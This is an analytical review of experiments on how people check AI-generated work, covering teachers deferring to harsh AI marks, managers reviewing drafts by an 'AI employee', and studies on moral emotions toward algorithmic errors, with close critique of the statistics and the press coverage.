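A mediation analysis splits the label's effect into two parts. The indirect effect is the amount by which the label changes a rating, multiplied by the change in the gap that goes with each point of that rating among teachers who saw the same label. The direct effect is whatever remains. For harsh marks, the analysis gave these results:

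| Mediator | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.218 | 0.124 |
| Responsibility | 0.143 | 0.196 |
| Intent | 0.057 | 0.284 |
| Fairness | 0.027 | 0.314 |
| Comprehension | −0.008 | 0.348 |

Only the indirect effects of perceived ability and perceived responsibility were significant. Goulas and colleagues divide each by the total effect of 0.300 and conclude that ability accounts for about 73% of it and responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to 120% because they come from separate models. Teachers who thought the marker able also tended to think it responsible, fair and well-meaning. The five ratings are so closely correlated that they probably measure mainly one general opinion of the marker. Each model's estimate for its mediator therefore includes some of the influence of the others.

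Even the separate shares are a little too high. The direct and indirect effects should add up to the total, as Schuler, Coffman and colleagues explain in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (2024), but here they add up to about 0.34 in every row. Using 0.34 as the total lowers ability's share to 64% and responsibility's to 42%.

More seriously, the paper gives conflicting accounts of what teachers thought of the AI. To explain the 73%, it states that when the mark was harsh, teachers saw the marker as more competent if it was labelled AI than if it was labelled human. Elsewhere it states that teachers rated the human marker as more able in both versions. Megalokonomou gave the second account in an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, saying that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable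 than a colleague.

The difference matters because teachers who rated the AI as less able cannot have deferred to it for being more able. The indirect effect is the label's effect on the ability rating multiplied by the change in the gap associated with each extra rating point. Suppose the AI label lowered the rating by one point. An indirect effect of +0.218 would then require the gap to be 0.218 smaller for each extra point, so teachers who thought the marker more able would have corrected it more, which is the opposite of deferring to it. If higher ratings instead went with larger gaps, the AI's lower rating should have led teachers to correct it more than they corrected a colleague.

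Goulas and colleagues try to reconcile the two accounts by pointing out that the AI's disadvantage in perceived ability was smaller when the mark was harsh. They suggest that harshness signals competence. In *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's article about the study, Megalokonomou says that people read strictness in an AI as competence.

But the paper also reports that teachers' opinion of the AI did not change between the harsh and lenient versions, while their opinion of the human marker did. If so, the AI's disadvantage shrank only because teachers thought less of a harsh colleague than of a lenient one. This suggests that the main result may reflect teachers' particular willingness to overrule a colleague who seemed too hard on a student, rather than deference to the AI. A group of teachers who saw the same 5 with no source attached would help to settle this, but the experiment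 didn't include one.

When the marks were too lenient, teachers rated the AI lower than a colleague on all five qualities, and those with a lower opinion of the marker corrected its marks more. All five indirect effects were significant and in the direction of fairer marks. But the label made no significant difference to the gap overall, so these low opinions explain at most part of what teachers did.

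The order of the questions makes any of these explanations hard to prove. Teachers rated the marker after deciding what to do with its mark, so a teacher who had left the 5 alone may have called the marker able to justify that choice. Schuler and colleagues stress that a mediator has to come before the outcome it is meant to explain. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues had 59 trainee teachers predict students' final grades with help from an AI and, after each prediction, asked how much they trusted it. The trainees reported much less trust after disagreeing with the AI, although nobody had told them which prediction was right. Because they gave these ratings afterwards, we can't tell whether they disagreed because they distrusted the AI or reported less trust because they had disagreed.

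Goulas and colleagues chose this order so that questions about the marker's competence would not influence the marks. This protects the main result but somewhat weakens the explanation of it. In *Survey Design, Order Effects, and Causal Mediation Analysis*, Chaudoin, Gaines and Livny (2021) found that the order of questions about mediators and the outcome can change the conclusions even when the treatment effect stays similar. They usually recommend randomising the order.

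Even asking teachers about their beliefs first would not have shown that perceived ability causes deference, because the researchers assigned the label at random but not the beliefs. An agreeable teacher might both speak well of any marker and leave any mark alone. An experiment would have to change perceived ability directly, for instance by telling some teachers that the AI has a good record and others that it has a poor one. Goulas and colleagues propose this kind of test and describe their own mediation results as suggestive. Their survey also had no questions about anger, shame or guilt, so it can't show whether weaker emotional reactions to a machine played any part.

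Teachers' poor opinion of AI marking clearly did not protect students from harsh AI marks. At the end of the survey, teachers' willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.03 on the scale from −5 to +5, and their view of whether it was ethically acceptable averaged −1.33. Three-quarters of the written comments that expressed reservations were about moral blind spots, such as an AI's inability to consider a student's illness or family situation. A teacher can hold that objection and still not check whether four right answers out of five should earn more than a 5.

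### Which teachers the label affected most

For harsh marks, the label had a larger estimated effect on teachers under 51 (0.463), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.442), humanities teachers (0.533) and those who rated their technological literacy highly (0.486). The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower.

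These results have attracted attention because younger and more confident teachers are often the first to adopt AI. Goulas and colleagues caution that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age. An effect can be significant in one group but not in another even when the difference between the groups is no larger than chance would produce. The researchers also compared teachers by gender, experience, school location and several other characteristics, and making more comparisons raises the chance that some results will look striking by luck. The division by technological confidence is also crude. The median teacher chose 4 out of 5, so the "low" group probably includes many people who are quite comfortable with technology.

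Monash Business School leaves out this caution and describes the younger, postgraduate and confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Even if the subgroup estimates are accurate, they don't establish that, because they measure the difference between the two labels within each group. Suppose younger teachers had an average gap of 1.1 under the human label and 1.5 under the AI label, while older teachers had 1.7 under both. The label would affect only the younger teachers, yet they would still correct AI marks better than the older teachers. A head teacher who used the subgroup results to decide who should check the AI's marks could easily choose the wrong people.

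### How far the result applies

Teachers could easily work out the fair mark from the list of right and wrong answers, so the experiment mostly measured whether they were willing to overturn a mark, not whether they could spot a subtle mistake. That makes the result more worrying in one respect, since many teachers let a visible error stand. But Goulas and colleagues point out that real marking is more ambiguous, which could make teachers rely more on either the AI or their own judgement, and the experiment doesn't show which.

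The study also never showed teachers a correct mark, so it couldn't measure a false alarm rate. Without one, it is unclear whether the AI label made teachers worse at telling right marks from wrong ones or only less inclined to change any mark. Each teacher marked a single exercise, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after finding several AI mistakes. All the teachers worked in Greece, and they were older and better qualified than Greek teachers in general.

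When AI marks real work, it makes both errors that are too harsh and errors that are too lenient. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a test of three leading models, as of April 2026, on 761 undergraduate psychology essays. On average, each model gave several points less than human examiners to an essay they had marked at 75 out of 100, and several points more to one they had marked at 50. The harsh errors therefore fell on the strongest work, so if university examiners behaved like the Greek teachers, the best students would be the most likely to lose marks from an AI label. However, an error of several points in 100 is much smaller than one of three in 10, and an essay has no list of right and wrong parts, so an examiner might leave such an error alone simply because they hadn't noticed it.

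The same researchers have planned a trial that would fill some of these gaps (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*). They aim to recruit 1,500 teachers, who will each mark several exercises. Some exercises will come with no suggested mark, some with an AI's mark, and some with an AI's mark and a short explanation. The researchers will also vary the accuracy of some of the AI's marks to test whether teachers accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. None of the suggested marks will come from a human, so the trial will not show whether teachers would defer as much to a colleague.

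## Managers checking budgets and job descriptions with planted errors

Managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues had to find the mistakes in budgets and job descriptions themselves, whereas the Greek teachers had one visibly wrong number to correct. On average, the source label made almost no difference to the managers' performance. Their F1 score averaged 0.48 when they believed an AI tool had produced the drafts. Calling the drafter an "AI employee" lowered the score by 0.004, and calling it a human employee raised it by 0.001.

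Much of the coverage reported that managers miss more errors when their firm calls an AI an employee. That finding comes from the minority of managers whose firms list AI agents on their organisational charts.

### The experiment

Emma Wiles of Boston University and three researchers at the consulting firm BCG surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. Of these, 857 returned for the experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. Participants had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could, flagging and commenting on anything that looked wrong. Finance managers received budgets and HR managers received job descriptions. According to State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026), one budget described a contract as cutting costs while the attached spreadsheet showed them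 rising, and one job description required more than ten years' experience for an entry-level post.

Only the introduction to the documents differed between groups. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on their department's organisational chart. The third group read a similar introduction about Alex, a person who had come from a similar job at another company.

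These introductions change whose draft the manager is checking, as well as the drafter's name. In the tool group the draft is the manager's own, and in the other two groups it is a subordinate's. The human Alex group is therefore a useful control for the effect of delegation. If delegation alone made managers careless, they would have caught fewer errors in the human Alex's drafts than in the tool's, but on average they didn't.

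### No effect on average

The 95% interval for the AI-employee label's average effect runs from about −0.04 to 0.03, so an average loss of more than about 8% of the F1 score is unlikely. Compared with the tool label, the AI-employee label also had no significant effect on requests for further review or on how much responsibility managers took for the documents.

Some managers misidentified who had drafted the documents. When Wiles and colleagues asked them afterwards, 76% of the tool group, 89% of the AI-employee group and 74% of the human-employee group answered correctly. These mistakes weaken any effect of a label, but probably not enough to hide a large one. Managers tended to think that knowing the source had affected their review. The tool group averaged 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 when asked whether it had.

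All three groups missed most of the errors. In the tool group, average recall was 0.41 and average precision was 0.70, so for every ten errors a typical manager caught about four and made nearly two mistaken objections. The managers were experienced and review such documents at least quarterly, but 20 minutes is a short time to check five. Most firms would probably gain more from improving their reviewers' recall than from changing what they call the drafter.

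The F1 score also leaves out some of the least careful reviewers. Wiles and colleagues gave no score to anyone who flagged nothing, and their F1 results cover only the 713 managers who submitted a review. The label made little difference to how many managers submitted a review, so the omission probably doesn't distort the comparison between groups.

### Firms with AI agents on the chart

In the survey, 23% of managers said their firm lists AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. In the paper's hypothetical example, a finance department's agent has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts approval memos, but a manager has to sign off before any money moves.

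Managers at these firms had an average F1 score of 0.44 when the drafter was called an AI tool. The score was 0.069 lower, or about 16%, when it was called an AI employee. The table shows the effect of using the employee label instead of the tool label in both kinds of firm, with intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| | No AI on chart | AI on chart | Difference (95% interval) |
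|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | +0.015 | −0.069 | −0.084 (−0.160 to −0.008) |
| Requests for further review, with a stake | −3 points | +22 points | +25 points (8 to 42) |
| Accountability given to oneself | +1 point | −9 points | −10 points (−20 to 0.4) |
| Accountability given to the AI | +2 points | +8 points | +7 points (−1 to 14) |

At the firms with AI on the org chart, recall fell from 0.37 under the tool label to about 0.30 under the AI-employee label, and precision fell from 0.70 to about 0.62. For every ten planted errors, managers caught about 3.7 and made about 1.6 mistaken objections under the tool label, compared with 3.0 and 1.8 under the AI-employee label. If they had only become more reluctant to object, their mistaken objections should have fallen too. They seem instead to have checked less well, though the change in precision is uncertain.

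Managers at the same firms did somewhat better when they thought a person had written the drafts, with an estimated F1 0.052 higher than under the tool label. The gap between ALEX-3 and Alex was therefore about 0.12, or a quarter of the score under the human label. This comparison bears most directly on whether people check an AI's work less closely than a colleague's, but it is rough because it combines estimates from two separate models. If these firms made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, only about 60 of their managers saw each label.

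### Asking someone else to check

When they could request a further review without giving anything up, 98% of the tool group at firms without AI on the chart did so. They had reason to, since they had worked under time pressure and, as Wiles and colleagues point out in a newer version of the paper, a further review creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone.

In the version with a stake, those who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Requests in the same group fell to 45%.

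At firms that list AI on their org charts, 50% of managers asked for further review when the AI was labeled a tool, and about 72% did when it was labeled an employee. Managers who saw the employee label caught fewer errors and passed more of the work to someone else. Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, calls this "passing the buck" in Rogelberg's (2026) *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says the managers didn't necessarily think the AI's work was good but felt that checking it was no longer their job.

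Under the ticket rule, most of these managers were probably right to ask for help, since they caught only about 30% of the errors on average. At firms with AI on the chart, the AI-employee label increased the share of decisions that matched the manager's performance, from about 51% to about 68%. This doesn't prove that the managers knew how badly they had done. When most people in a group have caught fewer than half the errors, more requests for help will mean more correct decisions, even if people choose at random. Still, asking for help after a poor check does less harm than signing off.

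The experiment ended before any second review, so it can't show whether the extra requests would have made up for the weaker checking. A rough calculation suggests they might have. Suppose second reviewers work independently and catch 37% of the errors that remain:

tool label: 0.37 + (0.50 × 0.63 × 0.37) ≈ 0.49

AI-employee label: 0.30 + (0.72 × 0.70 × 0.37) ≈ 0.49

In each line, the first number is the share of errors the manager catches. The bracket is the share of managers who ask for a second review, times the share of errors left over, times the share of those that the second reviewer finds. The firm catches about half the errors either way, but under the AI-employee label its managers ask for 44% more second reviews. If the second reviewers also think of ALEX-3 as an employee and catch only 30% of the remaining errors, the total share caught falls to about 0.45.

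### Who answers for the mistakes

After the review, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents, mainly among themselves, their team, the AI system and the firm's leadership. At firms with AI on the chart, managers in the tool group gave themselves 51 points and the AI 19, while those in the AI-employee group gave themselves about 9 points fewer and the AI about 8 more. One manager the researchers interviewed said of an AI's mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

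In The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles suggests why. Managers tend to treat a subordinate's mistake as their own responsibility, and they seem to feel the same about work they produce with a tool. With an AI employee, they can blame the technical team or the executives who wanted AI employees. The point about executives doesn't fit the data well, because at firms with AI on the chart, managers gave leadership about 3 points fewer under the AI-employee label.

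It is also unclear whether feeling less responsible made managers check less. Like the Greek teachers, they answered questions about responsibility after doing the task, so a manager who had skimmed the documents may have wanted to put the responsibility elsewhere. The paper's results by firm size don't fit this explanation well either. At firms with 1,000 employees or fewer, the AI-employee label moved 5.5 points of accountability to the AI, one of the clearer effects in the paper. F1 and requests for review hardly changed at those firms, so managers can apparently blame the AI more and still check its work just as well.

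Managers disagree about who is responsible for AI mistakes even when nobody calls the AI an employee. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. About a quarter would hold the employee who used the AI responsible for a serious error, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team.

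Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms give every agent a human owner who answers for its mistakes. They didn't test this remedy, and it may not be enough, since the introduction to the documents already described ALEX-3 as reporting directly to the manager.

### Whether the chart is the cause

The experiment randomly assigned the label each manager saw, so comparing labels within firms that have AI on the chart is a fair test, though a small one. The claim that the chart makes the difference is weaker, because managers were not randomly assigned to firms, and firms with AI on the chart differ in other ways. They are larger, with 31% employing more than 10,000 people, compared with 17% of the others. Their managers in the sample are more junior and use AI more often. These managers are also more likely to say that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% against 59%), but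 they did the opposite in the experiment.

Wiles and colleagues tested daily AI use, firm size and working in the technology industry one at a time, and none produced the same pattern. They did not test seniority. Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with survey questions. Managers who reported AI on the chart were more likely to say that their firm presents AI as a tool, as a teammate and as a way to advance careers, but they were also twice as likely to say that it discourages AI use (18% against 9%). Some firms may do all of these things. But if some managers ticked "yes" without much thought, the group may include firms that do not have AI on the chart.

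It also matters whether the researchers chose this split before they saw the results. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the labels and the main outcomes, including error detection and escalation. It doesn't mention the split by organisational chart or the division of accountability, though the analysis plan, which isn't public, may cover both. Ragnar Heil, a blogger who summarised the newer version by Wiles and colleagues, writes that the split was not their primary preregistered one.

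The evidence for the split by chart is weaker than it looks if this was one of several splits that Wiles and colleagues might have emphasised. A difference in F1 as large as the one in the table would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With four possible splits (by chart, AI use, industry and firm size), at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 11% of the time. This is a harsh test, because they had a theoretical reason to focus on the chart, which is that managers may take the phrase "AI employee" seriously only where their firm does. The evidence for a difference in requests for review is much stronger, since a difference that large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time, before any such correction. The differences in accountability are not significant at the usual 5% level. Readers could easily miss this because the paper's graphs show 90% intervals, which are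 about a sixth narrower than 95% ones.

Wiles and colleagues repeat the analysis with the human label as the baseline and find the same differences between firms with and without AI on the chart. The estimates match to the third decimal place, but this check adds no evidence, because the second model is the first one rewritten with a different baseline and had to give the same results.

Every manager who read about ALEX-3 also read that it was on the organisational chart, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chart from that of the name or the word "employee". A better test would leave out the sentence about the chart for half the managers. Until someone runs that test, a firm has no good evidence that taking its agents off the chart would make its managers more careful.

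### Where the 18% figure comes from

The most widely quoted number from the experiment is 18%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of a Harvard Business Review article, describes a study of more than 1,200 managers and reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI "was framed as an employee". BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the figure. Neither page includes the average effect, which was close to zero, and the 1,200 managers took the survey, while the experiment had 813. According to State of Brand's fuller account of the same article, the 18% is the difference between the AI-employee label and the tool label among managers at firms with AI on the org chart.

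The sample is therefore the same as for the paper's 16%, and the two figures probably differ because they measure different things. The 16% is the fall in F1 (0.069 ÷ 0.44), although the paper's abstract calls it a fall in "error catching". The fall in recall is about 19% (0.071 ÷ 0.37), or 18% with the slightly higher starting recall of 0.39 that the regression model implies. The newer version by Wiles and colleagues puts the loss at 17%. These differences hardly matter because the estimate is based on so few managers.

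Rogelberg's omission of the subgroup matters much more, because it makes the 18% loss appear to apply to everyone who read about an AI employee. The Star, HRD and Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* all report that the label made little difference overall. At firms without AI on the org chart, which employed most of the managers, F1 was 0.015 higher under the AI-employee label than under the tool label, a difference well within chance. An executive who saw only the 18% figure might expect the word "employee" to make any manager less careful.

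## Whether weaker anger, shame and guilt reduce checking

People may check an AI's work less closely than a colleague's because it upsets them less. This explanation requires that a machine's judgements and mistakes provoke less emotion than a person's, and that people check less when they feel less emotion. There is good evidence that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, but some other machine decisions provoke as much anger or more. It is much less clear that people check less when they are calmer.

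The emotion a reviewer feels also depends on their position. They may feel angry about a finding that is unfair to someone, ashamed when a report criticises their own work, or guilty about leaving a known error uncorrected.

### Less outrage when an algorithm discriminates

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies, which recruited almost 4,000 people and analysed answers from about 3,570. In a typical version, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, where women's applications got lower ratings than men's. Half the participants read that an algorithm gave the ratings, and half that a human resources specialist did. They then rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were.

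The table covers seven of the studies. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. A positive value in the table means a milder reaction to the algorithm.

| What participants rated | People in study | Algorithm | Person | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
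| Prejudice of whoever screened applicants (0–100) | 230 | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 770 | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
| Outrage at the company (0–100) | 458 | 65 | 60 | −0.14 |
| Blame and anger towards the company (0–100) | 211 | 54 | 60 | 0.19 |
| Outrage among Norwegian technology workers (1–7) | 155 | 6.16 | 6.60 | 0.34 |
| Outrage among US and Canadian adults (1–7) | 783 | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.28 |
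| The company's legal liability (0–100), men only | 225 | 49 | 67 | 0.61 |

The paper doesn't report the two values of d for reactions to the company, but they can be calculated from its averages and standard deviations. The difference in outrage at the company was not significant.

The outrage deficit is real but modest. A d of 0.42 means that a randomly chosen person who had read about the human would be more outraged than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In two of the studies, the difference in outrage was not significant at first, and Bigman and colleagues then recruited more people. This is of little concern here, even though it makes a false positive more likely, because they registered the extra recruitment publicly and the final p-values were well below the usual threshold. Five further replications also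 found the deficit. The largest, with 1,503 people in the UK, gave a d of 0.26, and the smallest, with 122 people, gave 0.80. The true effect is probably closer to 0.26.

People seem to be less outraged when an algorithm discriminates because they don't think it dislikes women. The 770 people in the main outrage study rated the algorithm as less prejudiced than the human, and this statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage. To test this explanation, Bigman and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm came from a company run by men and known for being hostile to women, and others that it came from a company run by women that paid both sexes equally. Outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7 when the company was described as hostile to women and 4.96 when it was described as paying equally. Outrage at the human discriminator averaged 5.85, so an algorithm can provoke as much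 outrage as a person if people suspect prejudice behind it. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the outrage may have been at the software company itself.

If this explanation is right, the outrage deficit should matter for only some errors. A wrong total or a misread regulation doesn't look malicious whoever is responsible, so an AI label would do little to reduce reviewers' outrage. The deficit is more likely to appear when an error wrongs someone, such as an employee accused of fraud on poor evidence. It could help explain why the Greek teachers corrected harsh marks less when they came from an AI, since a harsh mark, unlike a lenient one, has an obvious victim. But perceived ability could also explain this.

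Bigman and colleagues told participants about the discrimination, whereas a reviewer has to notice an error before feeling outraged by it. Weaker outrage could make reviewers less willing to correct or escalate an error they have noticed, but it is harder to see how it could keep them from noticing one.

### What people do when they are less outraged

The result for legal liability may not show that weaker outrage changes what people are prepared to do. Participants read that rejected applicants were suing the company, and found the company less liable when an algorithm had rated the applicants. But the lawsuit was for intentional discrimination, which requires proof of intent, so someone who doubts that software can intend anything has a sound reason to find the company less liable, however angry they are. Bigman and colleagues didn't measure outrage in this study, and the lower rating for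 prejudice accounted for most of the difference in liability.

The Norwegian study is more relevant to checking because one of the company responses that the technology workers rated was an internal audit. The workers were less outraged at the algorithm, but they were about as likely to want the company to respond. Bigman and colleagues combined the audit with a public apology and an effort to hire more women, so there is no separate result for the audit, and a study of 155 people could easily miss a modest difference. Still, these workers gave no sign that less outrage made them want less scrutiny.

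Workers who said they knew more about AI showed a larger outrage deficit. Choosing reviewers who understand AI may therefore do nothing to restore the missing outrage, though their knowledge may help them find errors in other ways.

Describing the AI as human-like may not restore outrage either. In the one study missing from the table, all 737 participants read about an algorithm, which was described to some as being like a person who forms tastes and opinions and to others as a tool. Participants rated the human-like algorithm as more prejudiced (60 out of 100, against 46 for the tool), yet outrage averaged 52 in both groups. Bigman and colleagues suggest that human-like descriptions also make people more trusting and forgiving, which cancels out the effect of seeming more prejudiced. A firm that gives its AI a name and a job title therefore can't assume that staff will react to its mistakes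 as they would to a colleague's.

After learning of the discrimination, however, participants were at least as outraged at the company when it screened applicants with an algorithm as when it used a human. The news raised outrage less when the company used the algorithm (41 points against 49), which fits the outrage deficit, but outrage in that case was already higher before the news (24 against 11). A firm that signs a faulty AI-written report would probably face at least as much outrage as one that signs a faulty human-written report.

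### Shame and anger after criticism from an AI

A reviewer is sometimes the person a report criticises, such as an audit manager responding to an AI's list of gaps in their own file. Defensiveness may then affect how they read the report. Two experiments from 2026 compared people's reactions to criticism from an AI and from a manager, and the results don't support the simple claim that criticism from an AI provokes less emotion.

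Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Shame or Anger?*, asked 265 full-time employees in China to read about Chen Yu, an employee criticized for falling short at work. A manager gave the criticism in one version and an AI evaluation system gave it in the other. Participants rated how Chen Yu would feel on scales from 1 to 5. They expected less shame after criticism from the AI than from the manager (2.88 versus 3.57), but more anger (2.25 versus 2.05).

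The fall in shame was large and the rise in anger was small, although the paper reports nearly equal Cohen's d values of 0.777 for shame and 0.762 for anger. Those figures are the standard deviations of the answers. Dividing the differences by them gives a d of about 0.89 for shame and 0.27 for anger. Participants predicted a fictional employee's emotions, which may differ from what they would feel themselves.

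Liao and colleagues then surveyed 659 employees at nine Chinese companies to find out how people act on these emotions. Employees who felt more shame reported more effort to improve their skills and take on new work. Those who felt more anger reported more effort to reduce the demands of their jobs. If shame does make people try harder, criticism from an AI could lead to less improvement.

The survey can't establish this, however. Answers about shame correlated at 0.86 with answers about self-improvement, and answers about anger correlated at 0.88 with answers about reducing demands. Given how reliable the questionnaires were, these correlations are about as high as they would be if each pair had measured the same thing. Employees may have expressed one general attitude in answer to both sets of questions.

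Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, gave 192 Hungarian employees identical feedback from an imaginary manager. The feedback praised them for meeting deadlines and told them to pay more attention to communication. The only difference was how the manager was said to have produced it. The table shows average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Manager wrote it | Manager wrote it, AI refined it | AI wrote it, manager reviewed it | AI wrote it, manager sent it unchanged |
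|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good the feedback felt | 4.76 | 4.48 | 4.43 | 3.86 |
| Willingness to correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
| How much they would dwell on it | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.20 | 3.45 |

Employees were much less willing to correct their mistake when the AI had written the feedback alone. They also felt worse about it, and they expected to dwell on it about as much. This contradicts the hypothesis, which predicts that people who are less willing to act would have weaker unpleasant feelings because they take a machine's judgement less to heart.

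Employees may have resented a manager who didn't take the trouble to write to them. They expected feedback written by the AI alone to harm their relationship with the manager, rating its effect at 3.23 out of 7, compared with 4.69 when the manager wrote it. An AI that sent criticism under its own name might provoke less resentment. Employees were more willing to correct the mistake when the manager had reviewed the AI's text (5.18, compared with 4.43 without review), but not significantly.

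Marót and colleagues caution that the effects may be smaller at work, where the source is less noticeable and people act instead of imagining what they would do. Only 64% of participants correctly said how the manager had produced the feedback, but the results were similar, and generally stronger, among those who did.

### When the machine provokes more anger

Machines can also make people angrier than humans do. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) described a car that was about to hit two pedestrians and could avoid them only by killing someone else. Either a human driver or an AI made the choice. In the first experiment, with 254 people in China, swerving would kill another pedestrian. Anger averaged 3.02 out of 5 towards the AI and 2.74 towards the human, a d of about 0.2. This difference would occur by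 chance about 4% of the time, and the study compared ten emotions, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

In their second experiment, with 269 people, the car could avoid the two pedestrians only by going off a cliff and killing its driver. Overall, participants were about equally angry at the AI and the human. They were angrier at the AI than at the human when the driver was sacrificed, but less angry at the AI when the driver was saved and the pedestrians were hit. Dong and colleagues suggest that people expect a car to protect its owner. If so, people's anger at a machine may depend on whether it does the job they think it is for. A reviewer who expects an AI to be good at arithmetic might be more annoyed by its wrong total than by a colleague's.

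People may also direct their anger at those who developed or used the AI. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 people on harm caused by AI decisions. Participants blamed the developers and users more when a decision was unfair or harmful, but this made little or no difference to how much they blamed the AI. A reviewer who finds an unfair accusation in an AI's draft might be angry with the colleague who submitted it. The AI label would then redirect the anger without necessarily reducing it, and the reviewer might check that colleague's next report more closely.

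Research on decisions about people's own lives is also divided. *For Me or Against Me?* finds that people think an unfavourable decision is fairer when it comes from an AI, and so react to it less negatively. In the eleven studies of *Thumbs Up or Down*, consumers were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a person, but when they were rejected, it made less difference which of the two had decided. The paper's explanation is that people easily attribute a rejection to something other than themselves, whoever makes the decision.

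### Guilt about an error in one's favour

The most direct evidence that weaker emotion changes behaviour towards errors comes from a study of shoppers and diners. In *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 128 people to imagine a restaurant bill with a mistake in their favour. Their intention to be honest about it averaged 5.00 on a scale from 1 to 7 when a waitress had made the mistake, and 4.12 when an AI system had. They also expected to feel less guilty about keeping quiet when the AI system was at fault (4.70 against 5.50), and a mediation analysis attributed about four-fifths of the difference in intention to this difference in guilt.

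A second experiment, with 303 people, used a shop that had charged $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90:

| | Human cashier | AI checkout | Self-checkout machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to report the error | 5.60 | 5.03 | 4.48 |
| Expected guilt about not reporting it | 5.52 | 5.10 | 4.83 |

Participants thought the shop equally likely to discover the error in all three cases, so the risk of getting caught probably doesn't explain the difference. They also reported similar empathy in each case. In a third study, 147 people considered only the AI checkout, and those who saw AI as more humanlike were somewhat more willing to report the error. The relationship was weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

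These experiments support a link between guilt and honesty, but the evidence that guilt causes the difference is limited. Like the teachers who rated the marker, participants rated their guilt only after saying what they would do. The guilt scale in the restaurant experiment also asked whether they would feel irresponsible and accountable. A person can feel less accountable without feeling less guilty, as some of the managers who reviewed work by an "AI employee" may have. This is less of a concern in the shop experiment, which used a longer guilt scale and found the same pattern.

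Reporting a billing error is also very different from reviewing a report. Giroux and colleagues told participants about the error, so they didn't have to find it. Participants stood to gain money by keeping quiet, whereas a reviewer usually gains only time. A diner may also worry that a waitress will have to make up the shortfall, a worry that doesn't arise with an AI. An error left in a report harms the client or student whether a person or an AI drafted it, so a reviewer's guilt towards them might not fall at all.

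The study is therefore most useful as a warning about errors that benefit the reviewer. An AI's draft might overstate a team's results or leave out a problem that would mean more work. A team leader who would feel obliged to correct such an error in a colleague's draft may be more comfortable accepting it in an AI's draft.

RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* found little evidence that people harmed by a bad decision would be less likely to hold someone accountable if an algorithm had made it. Where there was a difference, people were slightly more likely to turn to legal processes when an algorithm had made the decision than when a person had. They were responding to decisions they already knew were problematic, so the findings concern their stated willingness to object, not their skill at finding errors.

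None of these experiments gave people a report to check and measured both their emotions and the errors they caught, so the argument that weaker emotion leads to weaker review depends on theory.

### Whether a calmer reviewer checks better

Psychological theory gives reasons to expect either result. Anger makes people want to correct an injustice, so an angry reviewer may look harder for faults. But Dong and colleagues, summarising earlier research, also link stronger anger to less moral reasoning and a more self-centred point of view.

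*Judgment Under Emotional Certainty and Uncertainty* (Tiedens and Linton, 2001) offers a reason why anger might make people less careful. Angry people tend to feel certain, so they see less need to examine the evidence. In the paper's experiments, emotions that involve certainty led people to rely more on the expertise of a message's source and pay less attention to the quality of its arguments. An angry reviewer might therefore reject a report because of who or what wrote it and still miss a false figure in it.

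Fear and worry involve uncertainty, which Tiedens and Linton linked to more careful thinking. A machine can reduce one emotion while increasing another. In both driving experiments, participants reported more fear when the AI made the decision than when the human did. An audit partner who is uneasy about AI drafts may read them closely even without being angry.

The effect of shame is equally hard to predict. Liao and colleagues expect it to make people try to improve, while Dong and colleagues cite research in which ashamed people were less inclined to analyse causes. A manager who feels no shame at an AI's criticism might ignore the criticism, or find it easier to consider whether it is right.

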